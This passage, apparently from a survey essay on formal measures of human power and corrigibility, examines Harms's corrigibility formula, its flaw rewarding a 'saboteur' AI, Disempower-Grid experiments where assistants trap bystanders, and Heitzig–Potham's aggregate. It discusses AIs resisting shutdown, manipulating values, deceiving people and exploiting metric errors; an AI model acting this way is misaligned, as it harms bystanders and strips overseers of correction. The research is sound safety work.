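A measure that counts every open option as usable cannot distinguish these AIs. Ngo's average, in the "value attained" column, distinguishes the hoarder from the other two. The last column uses a measure by Max Harms, which compares how well a goal is met when the person acts on it with how well it is met when they act on an unrelated goal. With the servant, the average value is 3/4 when the person's request is based on their own goal and 1/2 when it is based on an unrelated one. With the other two AIs, the request makes no difference.

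When people make mistakes, Ngo's average is higher with the mind-reader than with the servant. Suppose the person asks for their favourite nine times in ten and otherwise for one of the other two outcomes, which are worth 3/8 on average. The servant then provides 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 3/8 ≈ 0.71, while the mind-reader still provides 0.75. An AI that maximised value attained would therefore stop taking requests as soon as it could guess people's wishes better than people could express them. In this example, the influence of the person's actions would fall from 0.21 to 0.

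These figures also complicate Turner's claim that a benevolent dictator obstructs most goals, which assumes that the dictator keeps serving the values people had at the start. A dictator that kept reading everybody's mind could serve each new goal as it arose, so it would satisfy non-obstruction in this game even though nobody could tell it to do anything. People under such an AI would have a great deal of power if power means getting what one wants, but none if it means that one's own decisions affect what happens.

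The second kind of power matters most when the AI is wrong. Someone who asks the servant for the wrong thing can ask again, but if the mind-reader misunderstands them, they can only hope it notices. Harms similarly argues that a machine confident it knows what people want better than they do will not shut down when they tell it to, because it judges shutting down to be a bad way to give them what they want.

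Influence is still a poor substitute for welfare. If an AI puts out a fire while the homeowner is asleep, the homeowner has no influence on the result, but hardly anyone would want the AI to wait for instructions. Someone judging an AI should therefore look at both influence and the value attained.

### How Harms's measure works

Harms proposed his measure in 2024 while trying to define corrigibility. He started from the idea that a person has power over some part of the world when their values affect it through their actions.

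His model has four parts. The environment, x, includes the AI's policy and everything else that comes before a person's values. The values are a function that scores outcomes. The person takes an action, which leads to an outcome in some *domain*, such as what they eat. The environment can affect all the other parts, and values can affect the outcome through the action or directly, for example when an AI reads the person's face.

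An earlier version compared the person's action with doing nothing. Harms rejected it because of a counterexample in which an AI watches a woman, Alice, and, as soon as she does anything, rearranges the world to suit the values it reads from her body language. The outcome would depend heavily on whether Alice acted, but not on which action she chose.

His final version separates the two routes by giving Alice one set of values and letting her act on another:

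local power(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

- v is the set of values whose power one wants to measure.
- w, which does not appear in the formula directly, is another set of values, drawn from a distribution called Q.
- d is the outcome if Alice's real values are w but she acts as someone with values v would.
- d′ is the outcome if her real values are w and she acts on them.
- E is the average over all these draws.

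Alice's real values are w in both cases, and v scores both outcomes, so only the action differs. If d is better than d′ according to v, the world must be responding to what Alice does. Harms describes this as asking whether the world would still look good if a good action had been a mistake. Alice's power in the environment is her local power averaged over values v, also drawn from Q.

In his worked example, Alice is a queen whose servants bring her dinner. She values broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. Under Q, each food is equally likely to have any whole-number value on the scale.

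Suppose first that the servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. Pizza then arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645, and cake and broccoli each arrive with probability 0.1775. The first term is

0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 + 0.1775 × (−50) = 44.5.

For the second term, Alice acts on values drawn from Q, which are equally likely to favour any of the three foods. Each food therefore arrives a third of the time, and the average value of these dinners, judged by her original values, is (80 + 10 − 50)/3 ≈ 13.3. Her local power is 44.5 − 13.3 ≈ 31.

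| Servants | Chance of pizza | Average value of Alice's dinner | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 64.5% | 44.5 | 31 |
| Reliable | 90% | 70 | 57 |
| Mind-reading | 100% | 80 | 0 |

Reliable servants raise the first term to 70 and leave the second unchanged, so her local power rises to about 57. Servants who ignore her orders and read her body language instead bring her the best dinners but reduce her local power to 0. The more often servants do this, the better her dinners are on average and the less local power she has. If they did it every other night and obeyed her on the rest, her dinners would be worth 75 on average and her local power would be about 28.

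The same formula detects an AI that forces people's actions without changing their values. Suppose pizza is the easiest food to make, and the AI makes Alice order it regardless of what she wants. Her action is the same whether it comes from v or from w, so d and d′ are the same and her power is 0. An AI that gives her a clear way to express her wishes increases her power, because it strengthens the connection between her values and her actions.

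### Why the distribution of values stays fixed

Using the AI's honest estimate of what Alice values as Q can give her a power of 0 even when her servants are perfectly obedient. If the AI is certain of her values, w always equals v, so her action is the same in both terms. Harms describes this as a kind of fatalism, in which her choices no longer seem to depend on her values because her values could not have been different.

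This would also give an AI a reason to make people's values more random. Suppose the servant from the three-outcome example believes that a second draw from a person's possible values matches the first 80% of the time and is otherwise unrelated. Power is then 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05. If the AI scrambled the person's values so that every draw was unrelated, power would rise to 1/4, but the person would get no more of what they wanted.

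Harms therefore fixes Q in advance and gives simpler values more weight, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Fixing Q removes the reward for scrambling because nothing the AI does to Alice can change Q, but it also means the measure doesn't depend on what she really values. Suppose hypnosis made her order her favourite food 99% of the time instead of 90%, and also made her love broccoli. For the original example's values, local power with reliable servants would rise from about 57 to 66, with nothing subtracted for the change in her tastes.

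### Changing what people value

Harms dealt with this by adding a separate term. He first defined *empowerment* as the average power people have under the AI's policy minus the average power they would have if the AI did nothing. He then multiplied it by the similarity between the values people are likely to have in the two cases:

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity.

Similarity is 1 if the two distributions of values are identical and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. It uses people's likely real values instead of Q. One formula he suggests is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose a woman's chance of still wanting to eat meat next year is 90% without the AI and 50% with it. The similarity is then 0.6, so the AI would have to increase her empowerment by two thirds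 to make up for the change.

The penalty is the same whether the AI hypnotised her or truthfully answered her questions about slaughterhouses. Harms acknowledged that his formula would discourage an AI from even talking about the history of philosophy. The formula might also lead an AI to brainwash people into forgetting what they had learned from it.

It also prevents an AI from protecting people from other manipulators. Suppose that without the AI, a cult would convert a man. If the AI keeps him away from the cult, his values differ from those he would have had, and this counts against the AI. A reader pointed out this problem, and Harms added that the AI could not even let people defend themselves with tools it had given them. In the extreme, the AI would manipulate people on behalf of whoever would have manipulated them without it. As with the baseline for non-obstruction, people would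 probably replace an AI that did nothing. If its successor then changed their values, the first AI would have a reason to change them in the same way.

Harms suggested imagining that the AI has a tiny chance of freezing for a minute, and comparing what people would value in that minute if it froze and if it didn't. The AI could then build somebody a fortress against propaganda without penalty if they asked for one, because freezing for a minute would hardly change their values. But slow persuasion would also escape the penalty, since an AI that changes somebody's values over ten years hardly changes them in any single minute.

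The product has another flaw when empowerment is negative. If an AI reduces people's power by 10 and leaves their values unchanged, it scores −10. If it does the same damage and also lowers value similarity to 0.1, it scores −1. An AI that could score 0 by doing nothing would choose neither, but ranking harmful AIs by this formula would put the manipulative one ahead.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that nobody has found a formal way to distinguish good advice from manipulation. One candidate he considers is whether the AI moves a person towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection, but it is unclear whether that has a definite answer or how to train an AI to care about it. Another is an AI that has no preference about what people end up wanting. Byrnes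 objects that a good teacher has to care whether the student understands, and that changing what people believe often changes what they want. Penalising large effects does not help either, because learning a true fact can change somebody's life.

Byrnes suspects that the problem lies in the idea of manipulation itself. People call an action manipulated when someone else's will seems to have caused it instead of the person's own, as if a person's will had no causes. The better an AI can predict how people respond to what it says, the less use it will have for the idea of an uncaused will. Byrnes expects that such an AI could slowly shift people's norms and describe this as helpful counsel.

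Harms replied that much of the ordinary idea can be kept with a little work. Another reader objected that there are clear cases, and that people can agree to influence in advance, as they do in therapy. That is true, but people who agree to therapy or coaching sometimes decide afterwards that they were manipulated. Another suggestion was to allow an ordinary amount of influence with each instruction. Someone who asks an AI to teach them philosophy would expect to change their mind a little, but not to be converted to one doctrine. Harms liked the idea but worried that an AI might use up the allowance on behalf of a propagandist who paid it. Rules against lies and threats would cover many of the clear cases, but a formula that an AI maximises also has to cover all the unclear ones, where a capable persuader would have the most room to influence people.

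### When values change over time

People's values also change without manipulation, so Harms tried calculating power separately at each moment and averaging the results. This brought back Ngo's original problem, because the AI would treat people at every future moment as if they might have any values, regardless of what it learned about them. It might therefore refuse to spend resources now in case somebody wanted them later. It might also refuse to shut down, because that would leave all those future people without an obedient assistant. An early command to make paperclips would also keep influencing the AI forever, since the person who gave it would still count in the average.

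Harms tentatively proposed giving most of the weight to the present moment, as best the AI can tell when that is. The AI would then act on what people say now. He left open how sharply to concentrate the weight and thought some weight on nearby moments might be useful.

### How the subtracted term can reward ruin

In 2025, Harms published a flaw in the measure of power itself. It appears most clearly if Alice's action always reveals the values behind it, and the AI knows her real values and can bring about any outcome. The AI's policy is then a function f(real, revealed), which picks an outcome for each combination of her real values and the values her action reveals. The formula becomes

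power = average over v and w of [v(f(w, v)) − v(f(w, w))].

In the first term, Alice acts on v although her real values are w, while in the subtracted term she acts on her real values.

Harms had expected the AI to serve the revealed values in both cases. In the subtracted term, the AI has no information about v, so he thought it could do little to make things worse for v in particular. He also thought it would risk lowering the first term if it stopped serving the revealed values.

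But an AI that knows Alice's real values can tell the two cases apart. If v and w are the same, the terms cancel. Otherwise, the outcomes the AI chooses when action and values match appear only after the minus sign, so making them worse raises the score. The AI can do this without knowing v by choosing something that is bad according to nearly all the values in Q.

Suppose there is a fourth outcome besides donuts, dogs and pancakes, called ruin, which is worth 0 to everyone. The servant still scores 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. A saboteur obeys when a person's action does not match their values, and brings about ruin when it does match. The saboteur's first term is still 3/4, because the action in that term never matches the person's values. The subtracted term falls to 0, so the saboteur scores 3/4, three times as much as the servant.

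In reality, people usually act on their own values, so the saboteur would obey in the imagined cases that give it its score and ruin the world in nearly all the real ones. This is a severe form of Ngo's worry that an AI might recognise a hypothetical case and behave differently in it.

Queen Alice's dinners could not have revealed the flaw because every food is worth 0 when averaged over the values in Q, so the servants have no food to serve that is bad by everybody's standards. The three-outcome game also doesn't reveal it until one adds an outcome that nobody wants. Scoring a few deliberately terrible AIs in a world where they can do general harm would have been a better test than adding more kinds of servant.

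Harms reported that none of the other researchers who read his work seemed to have noticed the problem, though few had examined the mathematics closely. He found it while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. Before he published the finding, Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, had proposed training AI systems with a formal corrigibility metric as the reward, citing his 2024 work for the metric. They planned to let agents practise with simulated people and then use successful runs to train language models. Such an experiment would have exposed the flaw only if the agents could work out people's real values and had some way of making things worse for nearly everyone. Harms had warned in 2024 that putting his formulas at the heart of training would be a grave mistake.

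### Two repairs

Harms considered two ways of repairing the formula. The first simply removes the subtracted term and keeps the average of v(f(w, v)). The second keeps a subtracted term but draws a third set of values, u, so that the action does not match the real values there either:

average of v(f(w, v)) − average of v(f(u, w)).

| AI | Original score | Without the subtracted term | With a third set of values | What people really get |
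|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Saboteur | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Both repairs remove the saboteur's advantage, but neither makes it score noticeably lower than the servant. Every term now concerns people whose actions do not match their values, so the score hardly depends on what the AI does when they match. (With a million equally likely sets of values, actions and values would match by chance once in a million draws, and the saboteur would lose a millionth of its score.) The score would no longer reward an AI for ruining the world, but it would give the AI almost no reason to avoid doing so if ruin were slightly more convenient.

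Removing the subtracted term also means that the score again fails to distinguish influence from good service. Harms included the term so that a score of 0 would mean having no power. Suppose one available outcome, such as a cure for a common disease, is worth 0.9 to everybody. Under the first repair, an AI that delivers the cure and ignores all requests scores 0.9. A servant that lets people choose between the cure and the other three outcomes scores 0.914 if they never make mistakes, but less than 0.9 if they choose wrongly one time in twenty. Under the original formula, the AI that ignores requests scores 0, because the cure arrives whatever anyone does.

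Harms worried about how the first repair handles unclear instructions. If the AI can't tell from someone's words what they want, it does best by serving the most typical values in Q. More resources and control would help it serve most values, so it might accumulate both until the person clarified the request. It would still have a reason to help people express themselves clearly, but it might take a great deal of power before they did.

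The second repair has a different problem. When the AI sees an action that reveals values r, the outcome d adds to its score

r(d) − average of v(d) over Q.

The AI therefore looks for outcomes that are worth a lot to the person but little under other possible values. Suppose an ordinary trip to the coast is worth 0.8 to a traveller and 0.5 on average over Q. Another way of arranging the trip closes all the other lines, and is worth 0.7 to her and 0.1 on average. The ordinary trip scores 0.3 (0.8 − 0.5) and the destructive one 0.6 (0.7 − 0.1), so the AI chooses the one she likes less. Harms noticed a version of this effect in 2024. He wrote that an AI could raise power by making each person's ideal world worse by other people's standards, but he was unsure how much this mattered.

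He thought the second repair would stop the AI from gaining anything by reading people's real values. But it complicated the formula further, kept the minus sign, and did not seem to him to capture what power means. He discarded the formalism, keeping it only as a cautionary tale, and added a note to *0. CAST*, the overview of his research agenda, saying "My attempted formalism failed catastrophically." His main advice was to distrust his mathematics and be extremely careful about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for human values.

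Harms still thinks corrigibility is a good aim. Even in 2024 he trusted people's ability to recognise bad behaviour in a concrete case more than any equation, and he preferred to train an AI on carefully chosen examples. A reader asked how to choose examples of avoiding manipulation when people disagree about what manipulation is. Harms answered that he would begin with a small set of familiar tasks, try to list every form manipulation could take in them, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else.

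## Combining the power of several people

Every measure described so far concerns one principal, but an AI that gives one person more options can leave another with fewer.

Suppose Ana is stuck behind a box in a corridor while Ben can walk around freely. With random payoffs, as for the railway towns, a person with k options has POWER k/(k + 1). An AI that works for Ana could carry the box outside, which would raise her from one option to four and leave Ben with his four. It could also push the box against Ben's door. Ben would then have only one option, and Ana would have five because Ben could no longer get in her way. An AI that maximises only Ana's POWER blocks the door, since 5/6 is more than 4/5. Compared with carrying the box outside, this raises Ana's POWER by 1/30 and lowers Ben's by 3/10, which is nine times as much.

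### Assistants that trap bystanders

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether trained assistants behave like this. They built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated grids with walls and movable boxes. Each contains an assistant, a user it tries to help, and a bystander its objective leaves out. The user and the bystander are programs that plan routes to their goals. Each earns a reward for reaching a star, though in some grids it must touch a key first. Both can stand on the star at once, so they do not compete for it. They cannot move boxes or walk through each other.

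The assistant does not know anyone's goal. It learns by trial and error to raise one of four scores for the user:

- empowerment, estimated as the information that the user's moves carry about where the user ends up,
- the variance of the user's final states, the substitute for empowerment that Du and colleagues used for their Lunar Lander copilot,
- the number of different states the user can reach in a fixed number of steps, or
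- the entropy of those final states, which is high when many of them are about equally likely.

All four treat the user as moving at random. They measure control over the environment or the range of reachable states, and none averages over goals.

To measure harm, the researchers tracked the bystander's empowerment and reward during training and compared them with their levels when the assistant acted at random. They gave the assistant different abilities in each of four example grids.

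| What the assistant can do | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | Block the bystander's hallway with a box |
| Walk around, only push boxes | Help the user less, harm the bystander about as much |
| Move any box from outside the grid | Rearrange boxes to the bystander's cost |
| Move any box, freeze the bystander for four steps | Freeze the bystander more and more often |

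The bystander lost power in every grid, whichever of the four scores the assistant maximised. In the hallway grid, the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but doing so would not have raised its score.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the hallway grid by moving the keys and goals. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment harmed the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which stopped the assistant from pushing the box across. The harm also appeared when the user and the bystander had different goals, so a conflict between their goals was not the cause.

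These numbers do not measure how common such harm would be elsewhere. The 110 versions share the same walls, so they are more like repeated tests of one building. The researchers designed the layouts by hand and say that the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. They also started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast as clear as possible, though they do not think this is strictly necessary.

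### Does the result apply to averages over goals?

The assistant's estimate of empowerment differs a good deal from average optimal value. The algorithm tries each possible first move, has everyone move at random for the remaining steps, and calculates how much the first move affects where the person ends up. Someone moving at random will rarely find an exit several turns away, so opening that exit hardly changes the estimate. Average optimal value would count that exit fully, because it assumes that a person who wants to leave will walk straight there.

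Heitzig and Potham prove that their measure of individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as channel-capacity empowerment when a perfectly rational person makes a single choice and each final outcome is one possible goal. But one measure can rise while the other falls, and the inequality can fail if the person makes mistakes.

The rewards in the experiment are closer to a goal-averaged measure, because the bystander plans a route and averaging its reward over many positions of the key and goal gives a rough average of attainable utility. Over the 106 layouts, this average was significantly lower beside an assistant that served only the user than beside one that also valued the bystander's empowerment. So an assistant can lower a bystander's average success across goals. The experiment does not show how often an assistant trained on average optimal value would do this, but the same cause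 would be present, because any measure of only the user's power gives no weight to the bystander's losses.

The assistant that valued both people maximised the sum of their empowerment. This worked well for the bystander, although Yang and colleagues had expected it not to solve the problem fully. The bystander's empowerment rose during training in 52% of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The user received a significantly lower reward as a result, and the researchers leave open whether a user should accept less help for a bystander's sake. They also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each of them can take.

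A plain sum treats a bit of power as equally valuable to everyone. Suppose an assistant can either leave a trapped user with 1 bit and a bystander with 3, or rearrange the boxes so that each has 2. Both outcomes total 4 bits, so the assistant has no reason to prefer the equal one, even though it would give the user four options instead of two.

### An aggregate that favours people with little power

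Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that distinguishes these two cases. If I_h is the individual power of person h, which they calculate from the person's chances of reaching each possible goal, the aggregate is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h),

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) is a positive number. With ξ = 1, powers of 3 bits and 1 bit give

P = −log₂(1/8 + 1/2) = −log₂ 0.625 ≈ 0.68,

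and powers of 2 bits each give

P = −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1.

Average power is 2 bits in both arrangements, but the aggregate is higher for the equal one. When ξ = 1, a person who can choose between k certain outcomes adds 1/k to the sum, so someone with two options adds 1/2 and someone with a thousand adds 1/1000. The sum therefore measures how restricted people are in total, and the minus sign turns it into a measure of power.

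The formula follows from these requirements:

- P depends only on the individuals' powers, regardless of who has which, and rises continuously with each of them.
- A person who has the same power in two situations does not affect which situation is better.
- Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing.
- Delaying everyone's goals equally does not change which of two situations is better.
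- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as the giver does not end up with less than the receiver.
- Some losses are so large that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.
- If one person's life has two independent parts, P for the whole is the sum of P for the parts.

The first two requirements imply that P depends on a sum to which each person contributes some amount f(I_h). A delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, and only three kinds of function keep all comparisons unchanged when this happens: a straight line, an exponential that grows without limit, and −2^(−ξI), which rises towards a ceiling of 0. Either the transfer requirement or the limit on trade-offs is enough to rule out the first two. Moving power to a weaker person leaves the sum unchanged with a straight line and lowers it with a growing exponential,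 and with both functions a large enough gain to one person could outweigh any loss to another. The logarithm comes from the last requirement.

The requirement about unlimited power would have been enough to select the third function. If f had no upper bound, a person whose power grew without limit would come to dominate the sum, but the requirement is that their contribution disappears. A designer who accepts this requirement and the delay requirement has therefore already accepted an aversion to inequality, so the first requirement deserves more scrutiny than its modest wording suggests.

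### How firmly the aggregate protects a last choice

Heitzig and Potham prove a limit on trade-offs. Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each, and an AI could take away one person's only choice in order to help the other k. Before the change, these people contribute (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) to the sum. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits contributes 2⁰ = 1, and the others contribute something above zero however powerful they become. The change can raise P only if it makes the sum smaller, which requires

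1 < (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ).

This is impossible if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, so in that case no gain to the k others can make up for the loss.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1 for this reason, and related it to the idea that each person has certain minimal rights. But ξ = 1 protects such rights very weakly, because the limit covers only one other person. If two others each go from two options to five, the sum falls from 3/2 to 1 + 2/5, so the AI should take away the first person's last choice. If there are 999 others with 1 bit each, a gain of about 0.0015 bits for each of them is enough to justify this.

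| ξ | Largest number of others whose gains can never justify the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 33 | About 8.6 billion |

If everyone on Earth started with 1 bit of power, a ξ of 33 would keep an AI from taking away one person's last choice to give everyone else more power. It would also make the AI neglect nearly everyone, because a small gain counts 2^ξ times as much for a person with one bit less power. At ξ = 33, the AI would give up almost any benefit to people with three options to help someone with two.

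For less drastic trades, ξ = 1 seems moderate. If one person loses one of 20 options, giving two more to another person who has 20 makes up for it, and so does giving five more to a person who has 40. A designer who likes these trades but also wants to protect everyone's last choice would probably do better to add a separate rule for that than to raise ξ.

### Compared with a plain sum and with helping only the worst-off

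A designer could also add up everyone's bits, or look only at the person with the least power. The aggregate lies between these two.

| Powers of two people (bits) | Plain sum | Aggregate with ξ = 1 | Power of the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 6 and 0 | 6 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 10 and 0.9 | 10.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The plain sum is higher for 6 and 0 bits than for 2 and 2, so an AI that maximised it would take away one person's choices to give the other 64 options. An AI that protects only the worst-off avoids this, but it also prefers 3 and 1 to 10 and 0.9, so it would refuse to raise one person from eight options to about a thousand if the other would lose a tenth of a bit. With ξ = 1 the AI would accept that trade, which seems right to me only if the other person doesn't badly need that tenth of a bit, and the number doesn't measure need.

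Turner's POWER already contains some aversion to inequality. With random payoffs, the sum of POWER over n people is n minus the sum of 1/(k + 1), while the aggregate with ξ = 1 depends on the sum of 1/k. The two will often agree. The sum of POWER is 1.56 for two people with eight and two options, and 1.6 if they have four each. The sum of POWER is slightly less protective, because raising one person from two options to six or more would outweigh reducing another from two options to one.

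The aggregate, P, is usually highest when an AI divides a resource equally between two people. Heitzig and Potham show that this holds if each further unit of the resource adds no more bits than the one before. P is higher when one person gets all of it if half the resource is nearly useless. For example, if two people with 0 bits both need the only wheelchair, and having it gives a person 2 bits, P is −0.32 if one of them gets it and −1 if each gets half.

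### Who is on the list

Leaving a person out of the sum has the same effect as treating their power as unlimited, because either way they contribute nothing to it. The bystander in Disempower-Grid was left out in this way. Who decides which people to include matters more as the AI does more to help those people.

People on the list can also lose out because of how a designer describes their goals. If the model lists Ana's one train to the coast eight times, in different colours, she appears to have 3 bits of power even though she has no choice of journey. With ξ = 1, her contribution to the sum falls from 1 to 1/8, and the AI prioritises somebody else. Comparing people's power fairly therefore requires describing their goals in equal detail.

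A worse problem is that every new person with finite power lowers P, however well off they are, because they add a positive amount to the sum. If Ana is alone and has 2 bits, P is 2, but it falls to 1 when Ben arrives with 2 bits of his own. An AI that maximised P could therefore have a reason to prevent births, and deaths could raise P if people were removed from the sum when they died.

The formal model avoids this by fixing the set of people in advance. A designer could also keep the dead on the list with 0 bits, so that Ben's death would lower P from 1 to −0.32, but this would not solve the problem with births. Dividing the sum by the number of people would remove the penalty for adding a person who is as powerful as everyone else, but the AI would still have a reason to prevent the birth of anyone likely to have less power than others. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics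 and the question of who counts as human will cause difficulties at large scales, and they leave both open.

### Power that people hold together

A group can have abilities that none of its members has alone. For example, a majority of voters can decide an election between two outcomes. An aggregate of individual powers can miss nearly all of this collective power.

Suppose three people vote, and each is equally likely to want either outcome. A voter gets her way unless both of the others vote against her, so her chance of success is 3/4 whichever outcome she wants. With ζ = 2, her power is log₂(2 × 9/16) ≈ 0.17 bits. If an AI replaced the vote with a coin toss, her chance would fall to 1/2 and her power to −1 bit, which would lower the aggregate.

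With 1,000,001 voters, one vote is decisive only about 8 times in 10,000. A voter's chance of getting her way is then about 0.5004, so replacing the election with a coin toss would lower her power by only 0.0023 bits. Suppose each voter can also choose between 1,000 products in a shop. Offering two more would add 0.0029 bits, so an AI could raise the aggregate by abolishing the election and expanding the shop, even though the people together would lose all control over the result.

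Heitzig and Potham suggest a remedy in a footnote: one could define every group's power by its ability to attain collective goals, and base the aggregate on all groups. Coalition logic, a formal language for what groups can bring about, gives such abilities a clear structure. *Beyond Ability* (2026) uses the rule that a larger group can enforce whatever a smaller group within it can enforce, so if a group can neither enforce nor prevent an outcome, no smaller group within it can either. With an odd number of voters, half of all possible groups (counting the empty group) contain a majority, so a measure that included every group would register the end of the election.

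However, 30 people can form more than a billion groups, so someone would have to choose the ones that matter, such as families, unions and towns. Real groups can also fail to do what their members could do alone, because people disagree or wait for each other. An AI could weaken a majority by making it harder for its members to talk to each other, and a measure that assumed perfect coordination would show no loss.

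Older measures of voting power, such as the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices, calculate a member's power from the groups they could join. De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, objects that the branch of game theory behind them covers only groups and their collective payoffs and leaves out individual actions. That omission would be serious in a measure for an AI, because the AI may affect a group only through what it lets individual members do or say.

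When people depend on each other's behaviour, an AI also has a reason to deceive them. Suppose two farmers share a well, and each will save water only if they expect the other to. An AI could tell each that the other has already cut back, and both would then have water all summer. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might mislead people about one another in cases like this, where the truth would leave everyone with less power. They suggest penalising the AI when what people expect of each other differs from what its model predicts.

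### Power over other people

Power to do things can include power over other people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales considers a group of people who use AI to seize power, disempowering everyone else. The aggregate would usually be much lower after such a takeover, because a few people gain power and a great many lose it. It is much less sensitive to power over others that nobody has used yet.

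Suppose an AI gives Ben the only key to the gate of Ana's street. Ana can stay at home or go to any of three other places when the gate is open, but she can only stay at home when it is locked. If one in a hundred of Ben's possible goals would lead him to lock it, Ana's chance of reaching each of the three places is 0.99. With ζ = 2, her power falls from 2 bits to log₂(1 + 3 × 0.99²) ≈ 1.98. In the aggregate, any benefit to Ana worth more than 0.02 bits would outweigh this loss.

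But Ben may have the one goal that leads him to lock the gate, and Ana's real power would then be 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham's AI would not take this into account, because it averages over Ben's possible goals. Even if Ben never uses the key, Ana may avoid annoying him because he could lock the gate.

One way to measure Ben's power over Ana is to take her power when he acts in the best way for her and subtract her power when he acts in the worst. Here the difference is 2 bits, however likely he is to lock the gate. But nearly every neighbour could do terrible harm if they chose to, so by this measure almost everyone would have great power over the people around them. A useful version would have to account for laws, habits and what people can realistically get away with. Heitzig and Potham did not study people's ability to affect one another's power, and they recommend combining game theory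 with research on how real people behave.

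## Building the measure into an AI's decisions and testing the result

Developers can use a measure of human power in four ways. They can audit an AI by calculating the measure after the AI has acted, forbid the AI to lower it, add it to the reward for some other task, or make it the AI's only objective. A flawed measure misleads an auditor, but it does more harm when an AI maximises it, because the AI then changes people's lives to raise the score even when this doesn't give them more power.

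| Use | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Records of what people wanted and what they got | Overlooks goals that people have given up |
| Constraint | A forecast of human power after each action | Every available action may break it |
| Term in a task reward | An exchange rate between power and the task | A large task reward outweighs the harm |
| Sole objective | A model of the world, the people and their goals | The AI exploits errors in the measure |

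### Auditing an AI from its logs

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how to audit an assistant with two figures from its logs. The hit rate, P, is how often people achieve the goal they were pursuing. The chance rate, Q, is the share of all the goals on a list that an average session happens to achieve. If outcomes do not depend on what people want, P and Q are equal. The auditor calculates

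d = P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).

If all the goals are equally likely, someone who watched the sessions could learn at least d bits, on average, about what each person wanted.

Suppose a travel assistant receives ten equally common requests, and each session ends with one of the ten trips. A trip chosen at random would match the request 10% of the time. If 80% of travellers get the trip they wanted, d is 1.97 bits, out of a possible 3.32. If an update lowers that share to 50%, d falls to 0.74 bits.

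The number of bits alone can mislead. An assistant that always books a wrong trip scores 0.15 bits, because its mistakes still carry some information about what the traveller wanted. An auditor should therefore also check that P is greater than Q. The mind-reading AI that ignores requests would still pass, because people get what they want from it.

Logs also leave out people who have stopped trying. If an update makes refunds impossible and customers stop asking for them, the hit rate may rise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of how people use AI assistants, reports a meaningful potential for disempowerment. It recommends following people over several sessions and conducting interviews, which could identify the customers who gave up.

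Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer their bound as a measurement, not as a training signal. An AI trained to raise the bound could do so by steering people towards requests that are easy to fulfil.

### Forbidding a fall in power

Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could pursue another objective provided that long-term human power does not fall, but warn that this condition may be impossible to meet. Suppose a storm will wash out one of the four roads from a village, and the AI cannot prevent it. The villagers will have less power tomorrow whatever the AI does, so no action meets the condition. The designers then need a second rule, such as choosing the action that reduces power least.

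They also need a baseline. If the AI has to keep power at its original level, it can double someone's options and later take half of them away. If it only has to maintain the present level, the baseline after the storm is the three remaining roads, and the AI has no duty to rebuild the fourth. Heitzig and Potham's version has this second weakness, because it permits an action if the expected future is at least as good as keeping today's aggregate power forever.

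Comparing each action with doing nothing would always leave the AI at least one permitted action, since it could do nothing. But someone would again have to estimate what would have happened without the AI's help, and the AI could stand by while people lost power for other reasons.

A constraint on aggregate power also lets the AI take options from one person if others gain enough. A separate constraint for each person would prevent this, but almost any useful action takes some options from someone. A new bus lane, for example, takes road space from drivers.

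### Adding other people's prospects to a task reward

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, gave an AI a reason to care about what others could do after it finished its task. When the AI finishes, it receives

α₁ × task reward + γα₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s).

Here s is the state the AI leaves behind, and V(s) is the value somebody could obtain from there. The sum runs over possible value functions with probabilities P(V). The value functions can belong to different people or represent different goals one person might have, so the sum can be an average of attainable utility over goals. The weights α₁ and α₂ determine how much the AI's own task and the value others could obtain count in its decisions.

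They tested this idea in a small grid world where two programs each had to fetch wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, build a box, and leave. Each step reduced a program's reward by 1. In one version, both acted at the same time, and the AI received its own reward plus α₂ times the other program's.

| Weight on the other program, α₂ | What the AI does | AI's reward | Other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
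| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

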